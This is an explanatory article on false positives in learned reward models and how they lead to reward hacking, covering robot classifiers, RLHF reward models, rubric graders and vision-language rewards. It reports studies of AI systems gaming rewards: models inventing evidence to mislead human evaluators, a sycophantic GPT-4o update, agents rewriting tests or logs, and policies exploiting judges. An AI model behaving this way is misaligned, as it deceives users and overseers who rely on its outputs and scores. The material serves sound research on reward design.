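# Reward hacking and false positives in learned reward models

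## How an agent is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a chatbot, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In chess or a video game, the rules determine the score. For much of what people want from robots and chatbots, there are no such rules, so developers train a second model, the *learned reward*, to produce the score. The learned reward sometimes rewards things its developer did not want, a mistake called a *false positive*. An agent can come to earn its score largely through false positives, which is usually called *reward hacking*.

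### One round of training

Training changes an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions or answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop for a language model. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with open weights, and sampled 16 answers from it for each training question. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each score with the average for that question's 16 answers, then adjusted the policy's weights slightly to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. The updated policy answered the next batch of questions, and the process repeated.

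Robots learn in much the same way, but they collect data more slowly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on tasks such as pushing a stick of computer memory (RAM) into its slot. The policy turns camera images into movement commands, and a learned reward checks the images for success. Each update draws half its data from a store of what the robot did and half from a second store, which starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. An operator can take over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck, and those corrections go into both stores.

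In either case, the score is the only information the update has about an answer's quality. An answer that scores 0.9 because it is right is reinforced as strongly as one that scores 0.9 because of a grading mistake. Since the updated policy generates the next attempts, answers that benefit from the same mistake are likely to appear more often in the next round.

### Why developers learn the reward instead of writing it

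The *true reward* is the score a developer would give if she could judge every outcome correctly. Sometimes she knows exactly how to define it but still can't compute it. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that has to push a rope into a target shape, using one image of the rope's current shape and another of the target. If the computer had the position of every part of the rope, one line of code could give a reward when each part was close enough to its target, but it has only the images. Earlier robotics projects got around this with extra hardware, such as a motion sensor on a door handle or scales under the objects. A rope would need sensors along its whole length, and Lin and colleagues point out that food or granular material would be even more awkward.

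Engineers can also help a robot by *shaping* its reward, which means giving partial credit for progress towards the goal. Luo and colleagues describe this as slow work that must be redone for each task and is not feasible for some complex ones. They train a yes/no classifier instead.

Helpfulness is even harder, because no sensor could measure it even in principle. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method emerged for hard-to-specify problems like this, where people often can't put their preferences into words. However, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey of the same title, note that picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, particularly for qualities like tone or politeness that have no single correct form.

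### Reward models, success classifiers and graders

A *reward model* is a learned reward that developers fit to people's choices between answers. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. A person asked who the South African president is. One chatbot replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The data include that choice but not the reason for it, so the label is equally consistent with a preference for the right name, the extra length or the careful tone.

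To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the question, $y_w$ for the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ for the one she rejected and $r$ for the score. The model sets the probability of her choice at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a person an even chance of picking either one. A one-point lead raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by maximising the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded choice in each pair. They usually build the model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number.

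The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reward model has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

A *success classifier* takes images or other observations and outputs yes or no. Luo and colleagues train theirs on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of everything else, which they collect in around five minutes by steering the robot through the task by hand. The classifier then usually labels more than 95% of a held-out set correctly. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, use the same method for RAM insertion and three other assembly tasks, with about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. Their classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when that number exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. They chose many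 of the negatives because they look almost like success, such as a RAM stick that is not quite all the way in or is in the wrong slot.

Developers usually train the classifier before the robot starts learning and then freeze it. *EvoHIL* (2026) explains that a later change in how the scene looks can corrupt the reward, so its system for robots that learn with a human in the loop does not follow this practice.

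A *grader* is a language model that scores an answer against the question, a reference answer or a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria written for that one task. One question from Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but giving it all at once is risky, and the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. Of the rubric's seven criteria, the two essential ones are using the formula correctly and recommending roughly 150 mEq. The other five include explaining why a partial correction comes first. In the simplest version, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

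An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq could hurt somebody and should fail the dosing criterion. Suppose the grader marks the criterion as met because the number 150 appears somewhere in the text. In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With these weights, the grader's mistake adds 0.19 to the policy's reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

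### Counting the mistakes

When a score amounts to credit or no credit, an attempt has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a made-up example of 1,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed.

| | Attempt truly succeeds (100) | Attempt truly fails (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward gives credit** | true positive: 90 | false positive: 45 |
| **Learned reward gives none** | false negative: 10 | true negative: 855 |
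| **Rate of credit** | true-positive rate (TPR): 90/100 = 90% | false-positive rate (FPR): 45/900 = 5% |

The TPR is the share of real successes that receive credit, and the FPR is the share of real failures that do. Here, the attempt failed in 45 of the 135 cases where the learned reward gives credit, or a third, even though both rates look respectable and its accuracy is 94.5%, about what Luo and colleagues report for their classifiers.

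This happens because failures outnumber successes nine to one, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of attempts. The imbalance is worst when the policy is bad at the task. If both rates stay the same but only 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed, about 85% of the credit goes to failures. With 500 successes, about 5% does. A learned reward can therefore be a poor guide at the start of training and a decent one later, provided that the policy improves enough and the error rates stay fixed as it changes.

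A reward classifier's error rate per image is different from its error rate per attempt. In Johannsmeier and Narang's RAM task, the policy acts ten times a second for up to 200 steps and the classifier gives a reward at each step, so one failed attempt offers 200 chances of a false positive. If the classifier were wrong on only 1% of these images, independently each time, 87% of failed attempts would contain at least one undeserved reward. Real errors on neighbouring images are correlated, which lowers this figure.

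*Youden's index* is the TPR minus the FPR, 0.85 in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checking, uses it as the factor by which such errors scale down the training signal. The review defines both kinds of error against the reward that the designer intends, and notes that specifying this reward already involves a choice. For example, if a maths answer reaches the right number through faulty steps, giving it credit is correct if the designer wants only right numbers, but a false positive if she wants valid reasoning.

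Reward models fit the table less well because they give a continuous score. The nearest equivalent of a false positive is an answer that scores higher than a better one.

### From a wrong score to reward hacking

A false positive is one attempt that the reward model scores too high, and the policy may never learn anything from it. Reward hacking means that training has taught the policy to behave in ways that collect learned reward without serving the true objective, or while harming it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as a model that looks good under evaluation but does not do what its developers intended. Theorists also use a stricter definition, under which the true reward must fall. The policy does not need to plan to hack the reward, because it is enough that some behaviour gets undeserved credit and the update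 makes that behaviour more frequent.

An agent with access to files or tools may interfere with the scoring itself by rewriting the tests that check its work or altering the logs that a grader reads. Wang and colleagues list this as a separate level of exploitation. The problem comes from what the agent can access, so a more accurate learned reward would not by itself remove it.

False positives don't always lead to reward hacking. Luo and colleagues' classifiers made mistakes, but the robot still succeeded at RAM insertion in 100% of evaluation trials after an hour and a half of training. The operator probably helped a good deal by correcting the robot and collecting extra examples where the classifier misjudged.

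In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, three stronger models that took no part in the training judged the rubric criteria for which the trained model had just begun to receive credit. Early on, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit. That share climbed to 65% as training went on, while the grader's scores kept rising. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges can also be wrong, but because the study counts only unanimous rejections, the true share of undeserved credit is more likely to be higher than lower.

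The better grader made mistakes throughout, but its share of undeserved credit held steady, while the weaker grader's share grew by 26 percentage points under the same training settings. When does training amplify the errors in a learned score rather than leave them harmless?

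## Where false positives in learned rewards come from

Training amplifies a grading error when the policy can reproduce it. If a grader overrates one answer in fifty at random, no particular behavior earns extra reward, so training has little to reinforce. If it overrates every answer that ends in a confident summary, the policy can learn to end its answers that way. An error that recurs whenever the behavior has a certain feature is a *systematic error*. Systematic errors enter a learned reward in several ways, and how an error entered largely determines what would remove it.

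### Evaluators who can be fooled

A reward model fitted to people's judgements also learns their mistakes. An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them a score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one closer to the goal. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, summing the predicted reward over each clip, and trained the agent on the model's rewards.

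OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. On flat video, this is hard to tell from a real grasp. Whenever an evaluator picked such a clip, the reward model's score for that pose went up, and the policy produced the pose more often. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

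Language models can do something similar with arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using tasks where they could check every answer. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled which answer was right.

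The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, in separate runs against two reward models. They fitted one to people's judgements of arguments on this kind of question, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. A third run used programming problems, for which there were too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Instead, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the problem's automatic tests (34 on average). Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in their pilot study usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. Since this reward was written by hand, the third run is only a comparison for the other two.

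They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that the human evaluators accepted as right, counted on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

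| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' FPR before training | Evaluators' FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model (Chatbot Arena) | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort. The readers used up their three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

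After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to spot. Before training, it invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were coherent and its statistics looked plausible. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of made-up figures. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them hard to read and relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

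Evaluators had only three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage and would probably have caught more errors with more time. However, hurried labelling cannot explain the whole effect. The task-specific reward model learned from the judgements of people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and its false-positive rate still rose by 24 points, as much as with the Chatbot Arena model.

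### Behavior missing from the training data

A reward model outputs a number for whatever it receives, including behavior unlike anything in its training data. Christiano and colleagues saw this cause problems when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program, rather than human evaluators, supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more points in the game. The labels were exact, but they covered only the agent's play at the start of training, and the reward model had captured only part of how the game is scored.

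A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), tested this on nine Atari games. The agent got a head start from recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model, again mostly with labels from a program that read the game's score. The fullest version of the experiment used 6,800 comparisons between clips of 25 steps each. These covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 0.7% of the agent's 50 million steps of play. For the rest, the reward model had to generalize from the clips it had seen.

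In the normal setup, the labelled clips came from the agent as it trained, so the reward model and the policy developed together. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the finished reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. In those games, the new agent had found behaviors that the frozen model mistakenly scored highly.

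The first agent could presumably have found some of the same loopholes. But once an exploit became common in its play, fresh comparisons would have included it, and the next update to the reward model would have lowered the exploit's predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labeling continued, the game score sometimes dipped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when they had deliberately made some of the labels wrong.

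Developers of language models often keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes, as in the frozen experiment. Wang and colleagues describe how strong training pushes a policy towards kinds of answers that are rare in the reward model's data. They argue that the scores for these answers come to depend mostly on surface features that used to correlate with quality.

### Features that only accompany quality

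A single choice, like the one about the South African president, doesn't show which feature of the answer decided it. When a developer fits a reward model to thousands of such choices, any feature common among the preferred answers tends to raise the score, whether or not it made those answers better. Length, tidy formatting and an authoritative tone are also easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so Wang and colleagues expect training to increase them first.

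*Spearman correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 with answer length for one reward model on preference pairs. This isn't necessarily an error, since longer answers are sometimes better. The paper's result on hedging, the use of phrases like "it may be" or "in some cases", is stronger evidence of error. In one of its training sets, a control, the preferred answers happened to contain more hedging than the rejected ones. After training on this set, the correlation between hedging and the reward model's preferences rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The retrained model still had a 9.5% preference for harmful answers in the evaluation set, where harmful answers contained more hedging on average. The paper gives hedging as a possible explanation.

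Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on a fixed reward model with each of four standard algorithms. Its answers became 31% to 47% longer. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, the score stayed at 6.3 or 6.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 15.8% to between 25% and 26%. The length-corrected win rate rose less, from 15.5% to between 21% and 23%, so part of the improvement came from length and the rest was real, at least by the judge's assessment. When the starting model was the larger Llama-3-8B, answers grew by 15% to 21%.

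Policies can learn stranger exploits than long answers. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training a language model to talk like a person, with another small language model as the judge. The policy learned to write implausibly long monologues, reaffirm details nobody had questioned, ask needless follow-up questions, and repeat recent lines word for word. It also used brackets to fit several possible replies into one, which presumably gave the judge more chances to find something it would credit. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy then learned new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was not used in the training.

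Testing a reward model's accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and one reply offers sympathy and then three short tips in a bulleted list. The reward model chooses the right reply, so it would pass an accuracy test, but its reasoning relies entirely on the bullets. In the paper's experiments, policies trained on reward models that often chose correctly for the wrong reasons got worse, because they learned to produce the cues those models relied on.

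The same cue does not work on every reward model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on altered inputs, using ten measures for each model. InternLM2-7B-reward had statistically significant weaknesses on seven of the ten, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had none. The paper suggests that some of the models may depend more on matching words than on meaning. A developer therefore can't assume that the known biases of somebody else's reward model apply to hers.

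People take similar shortcuts when they judge answers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or *sycophantic*, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed with her regardless of the facts. Apologies could also mislead a reward model, since they look like a sign that a chatbot has corrected itself. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured how chatbots reply when a user disagrees with them. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 58.7% still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one. The study did not involve reward models, but a reward model that treated the apologies in these replies as evidence of a correction would have been wrong more often than not.

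### Several goals in one score

Developers often add several rewards together, and the total can credit behavior that the main reward was holding back. Take a made-up example with two signals, each scoring answers from 0 to 1. The main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. A second signal, from users' ratings, gives the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If the second signal has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the honest answer's lead is

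$$\big[(1-w)\cdot 1.0 + w\cdot 0.3\big] - \big[(1-w)\cdot 0.6 + w\cdot 0.9\big] = 0.4 - w$$

Raising the weight on user ratings above 40% switches training from reinforcing honesty to reinforcing flattery, although neither the main reward nor the ratings have changed. The policy would then learn to flatter even if the main reward passed every test of its accuracy.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the incident, explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's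 replies. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

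A single set of labels can also mix two goals. Ibarz and colleagues asked human contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, perhaps to encourage exploration. The reward model then gave high scores to those movements, and the agent got stuck repeating them, in what the researchers call "reward pits". Human labels led to clearly worse play than the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, but better play in Beamrider. Extra guidance of this kind can work. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright, the robot learned to move better than it did with exact labels.

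### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

A *label error* is a mistake in the judgements, such as when an evaluator prefers the clip in which the robot only seems to grasp the object. A *generalisation error* occurs when the labels are right but the learned reward is wrong for behaviour the labels don't cover, as in the endless Pong rallies.

Collecting more labels in the same way does not remove a systematic label error. Suppose that evaluators prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one in 60% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong answer a lead of about 0.4 points. Ten times as many labels from the same evaluators would only make the reward model's estimate of that lead more precise. To remove the error, the developer has to change how people judge, as the researchers did when they added the white lines.

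More data can reduce a generalisation error if the new data differ from the old. Another thousand clips of a beginner playing Pong would teach the reward model very little about winning points, but a hundred clips of a stronger player might teach it a lot. Similarly, if the preferred answer is nearly always longer, the reward model can't learn from more pairs like these whether length or content mattered. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* avoided this in its main training sets by controlling length and hedging when generating the answers. In its medical set, for example, the preferred answers averaged 221 tokens and the rejected ones 235, so a preference for length would not have helped predict the labels.

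A bias towards length can come from wrong labels or from bad generalisation. The labels are wrong if people choose the longer answer even when it is worse. If they choose correctly but the better answers in the data happen to be long, the reward model may wrongly learn to prefer length. The reward model may look the same in both cases, so a developer has to compare its judgements with ones she trusts more. Ibarz and colleagues could do this because Atari games have a true score. When a program labelled the data using that score, label errors were ruled out, and the reward models fitted the data well. Poor results with human labels then had to come from mistakes by the contractors or from the contractors wanting something other than a high game score. For example, the contractors penalised the agent for dying in Montezuma's Revenge, but the game's score does not.

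The success of labelling the agent's new behavior during training also depends on who does the labelling. Such labelling closed the loopholes in the Atari games, where most of the labels came from a program that read the score, so no clip could fool it. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on the task-specific reward model and 65% afterwards. New labels from those readers after training would have contained more false positives than labels from before.

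## Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

A learned reward can credit a failure or miss a success. Accuracy counts these mistakes equally, but they often have very different effects in training robots and game-playing agents. For example, if the reward for putting a cup on a shelf misses one in three successes, the robot still earns credit for the rest, so it keeps improving, only more slowly. If the reward credits holding the cup in front of the shelf, the robot can collect that credit without letting go of the cup, and each update makes it more likely to do so.

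### A reaching task with deliberately wrong rewards

Lin and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a given point. The true reward was positive when the gripper was close enough to the point and negative otherwise. The researchers flipped each negative reward to positive with a fixed probability in some runs, and did the same to positive rewards in others. The arm still learned the task when a very large share of its successes received negative rewards, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

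Suppose a reward model gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, but mistakes a failure for a success with probability $a$ and a success for a failure with probability $b$. A success then earns $1-2b$ on average and a failure earns $2a-1$, so the gap between them is $2(1-a-b)$. Raising either error rate by the same amount narrows this gap equally, so the average reward doesn't explain why false positives do more harm than missed successes.

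At the same error rate, a reward model produces many more false positives than missed successes while the policy is still bad at the task, because failures far outnumber successes. If the arm is at the target in 50 steps out of 1,000, missing 10% of successes produces 5 wrong rewards, while crediting 10% of failures produces 95. This probably explains much of the result.

Since no reward computed from camera images is likely to be perfect, Lin and colleagues chose one whose only mistake is the less harmful one, missing successes. Their *indicator reward* is positive only when the robot's current image is identical to an image of the goal. Identical images show the same state, so there are no false positives, but two camera images almost never match exactly, so the reward misses nearly every success.

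*Goal relabeling*, a technique from earlier work, makes this reward usable. Suppose the robot tries to push a rope into an S shape but makes a C. The training algorithm takes the record of the last push, replaces the goal image with the image of the C, and recomputes the reward. The images now match, so the push earns a positive reward, and the robot learns something about making a C. This works because a push moves the rope the same way whatever the robot was aiming for.

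Lin and colleagues replaced the goal in 45% of the records with the image the robot had just reached, which gives a positive reward. In another 45%, they used an image from later in the same attempt, which almost always gives a negative reward but teaches the robot how early moves lead to later outcomes. The other 10% kept their original goal. They also discarded records with a negative reward if the algorithm's estimate of future reward was so high that the robot had probably reached the goal already.

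This strictness adds only a limited number of steps. A policy trained on the indicator reward goes to one exact state, even though any nearby state would be acceptable. If the quickest route to an acceptable state takes $t$ steps, and getting from any acceptable state to any other takes at most $d$, the fully trained policy needs at most $t+d$ steps. With $t=20$ and $d=2$, the policy takes at most 10% longer than the quickest route.

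In three simulated tasks, the method did nearly as well as training on the true reward. On the rope task, it was the only method to reach reasonable accuracy without access to the true reward. Agents trained on learned measures of image similarity found states that scored highly without reaching the goal. The method also matched training on the true reward on a physical arm that had to reach a given position. On that arm, training on the indicator reward without the 45/45/10 mix and the filter eventually diverged, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the large number of negative rewards, many of them false. Training can therefore tolerate some missed successes, but not an unlimited number.

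### Matching behavior to an instruction

The indicator reward needs a picture of the goal. When the goal is a sentence, developers often use a vision-language model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The reward is the *cosine similarity* between the embedding of the agent's behavior, $E(\tau)$, and that of the instruction, $E(l)$:

$$\cos = \frac{E(\tau)\cdot E(l)}{\|E(\tau)\|\,\|E(l)\|}$$

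Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that this measure is prone to false positives because it depends more on shared elements than on what happened. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by only one word but lead to different outcomes.

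Missing or misordered steps can also cause false positives. As a simplified example, suppose the embedding of "pick up the tool, then fix the machine" is the sum of two perpendicular embeddings of equal length, one for each step. An agent that only picks up the tool scores 0.71. An agent that does both steps in the wrong order scores 1, because a sum is the same in either order. Real embeddings are more complicated, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that compact ones are largely insensitive to order. This could be dangerous in a safety procedure that requires turning off a machine before repairing it.

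The researchers tested for these errors by playing clips backwards, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two steps, and cutting off half of a two-step task. The similarity scores stayed high even though the behavior no longer matched the instruction. The researchers had already included similar manipulated examples as negatives when they adapted the models to the games.

They then trained agents in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, Minigrid asks the agent to visit objects in a given order, and Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which points are rare. Each game came with a walkthrough, and the agent worked on one instruction at a time, moving to the next after it had collected a set amount of reward. A false positive could therefore reward the agent for the wrong behavior and also make it skip an instruction it had not carried out.

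In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. The researchers compared two vision-language rewards with DEIR, a curiosity-style reward for seeing new things that ignores the instructions. Averaged over the three games, agents with the ELLM- reward, which evaluates a stretch of recent behavior, scored 41% worse than agents with DEIR. Agents with Pixl2R, which evaluates only the current frame, scored 49% worse. Agents with no added reward scored 28% worse than agents with DEIR, so on average adding a vision-language reward lowered scores.

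False positives may not explain the whole gap. In Crafter, Huang and colleagues found that the walkthrough itself got in the way, for example because it had no instructions for a zombie attack. Even so, the Crafter result shows that a good test result on familiar data guarantees little about training. On held-out examples, about 98% of the credit the two reward models gave was correct, but the agents trained with them still scored far below those with no added reward. An agent in training does many things that never appear in an expert's recorded play.

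### Adding false credit and removing true credit

To compare the two errors directly, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that could read the game's internal state. One version rewarded the agent for reaching subgoals but left out a given percentage of them. Another rewarded every subgoal and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations, covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards hurt the agents more than the missing ones did.

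This comparison is slightly uneven. At the 10% setting, a game with 20 subgoals and 2,000 possible positions would lose 2 rewards but gain 200 false ones. As in the reaching task, the result depends on both the harm of each mistake and the number of mistakes. This may be realistic, since there are usually many more ways to fail than to succeed, but it doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one missed success.

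Another experiment in Montezuma's Revenge avoids some of this problem. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. Most agents also received a curiosity reward, this time from random network distillation (RND). The table shows the results of adding different kinds of credit for following the walkthrough. The area under the learning curve is higher when an agent earns more reward sooner.

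| Curiosity reward | Credit for following instructions | Success rate | Area under learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0% | All failed |
| No | Exact, in the right order | 100% | 0.287 |
| Yes | None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Yes | Exact, in the right order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Yes | Smaller rewards anywhere near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Yes | Credit for steps in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

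When an agent gets no credit for following instructions, the reward misses every success. This did little harm when the agent also had curiosity to guide it, while inaccurate credit did serious damage. Without curiosity, the agent never reached the door, which was the worst possible result. The claim that missed successes are tolerable therefore depends on the agent getting a useful signal from another source.

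The failures also had recognisable causes. When an agent got credit for being near a target, it could earn some while falling off a nearby cliff. When it got credit for following the instructions in any order, it kept trying to carry out the last one, which was to walk left to the door, although the door needs a key. Completing every step would still have earned the maximum reward, so the best policy had not changed, but the agent got stuck before finding it.

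### The argument from optimistic estimates

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry, using a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021. They treat the added reward as a hint, $h(s)$, about how much future reward the agent can expect from state $s$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most it can really get from there, and $\tilde V^*(s)$ the most it can get in a modified game that includes the hints. The loss from relying on the hints, called the bias, has an upper bound:

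$$\text{bias}\le(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning more reliance on the hints. The left-hand sum adds up hints that are too low, but only along the best policy's route. The right-hand sum adds up hints that are too high along the agent's own route. The agent chooses its route partly by following the hints, so an overestimate, unlike an underestimate, draws it towards the states where the hint is wrong, and the error can reinforce itself.

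The right-hand sum is never positive if the hints are *pessimistic*, meaning that no hint exceeds the best immediate reward plus the discounted hint for the next state. One overestimate can break this condition, but so can a missed success. If a state gets exactly the right hint and every state after it gets a hint of zero, the condition fails at the first state, although no hint was too high. Incomplete credit may therefore mislead an agent even when none of it is false. The formula gives only an upper bound on the agent's loss, so the actual loss may be smaller, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously extended it to rewards like ELLM-, which judge a stretch of behavior.

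### A stricter reward

The proposed remedy, called BiMI (binary mutual information), changes how the agent receives the similarity score. Write $p(l_k\mid\tau)$ for the score of behavior $\tau$ on instruction $l_k$. The new reward is

$$r(\tau,l_k)=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l_k\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l_k),\,0\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the score reaches a threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The agent gets this credit only once per instruction, so it can't build up reward by hovering near a target. The researchers score a collection of genuine matches and aim for a threshold that at least 90% of them reach. This controls how many successes the reward misses, but not the share of failures that receive credit. In Minigrid, only about 70% to 73% of the credit on test data was correct at this threshold.

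The second term, $p(l_k)$, is the fraction of steps in the previous training round at which the score for that instruction reached the threshold. If the score for "climb the ladder" reached the threshold on 30% of steps, it probably sometimes did so when the agent was not climbing a ladder, and the credit falls from 1 to 0.7. If it did so on only 2% of steps, the credit would be 0.98.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
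|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, one-time credit only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
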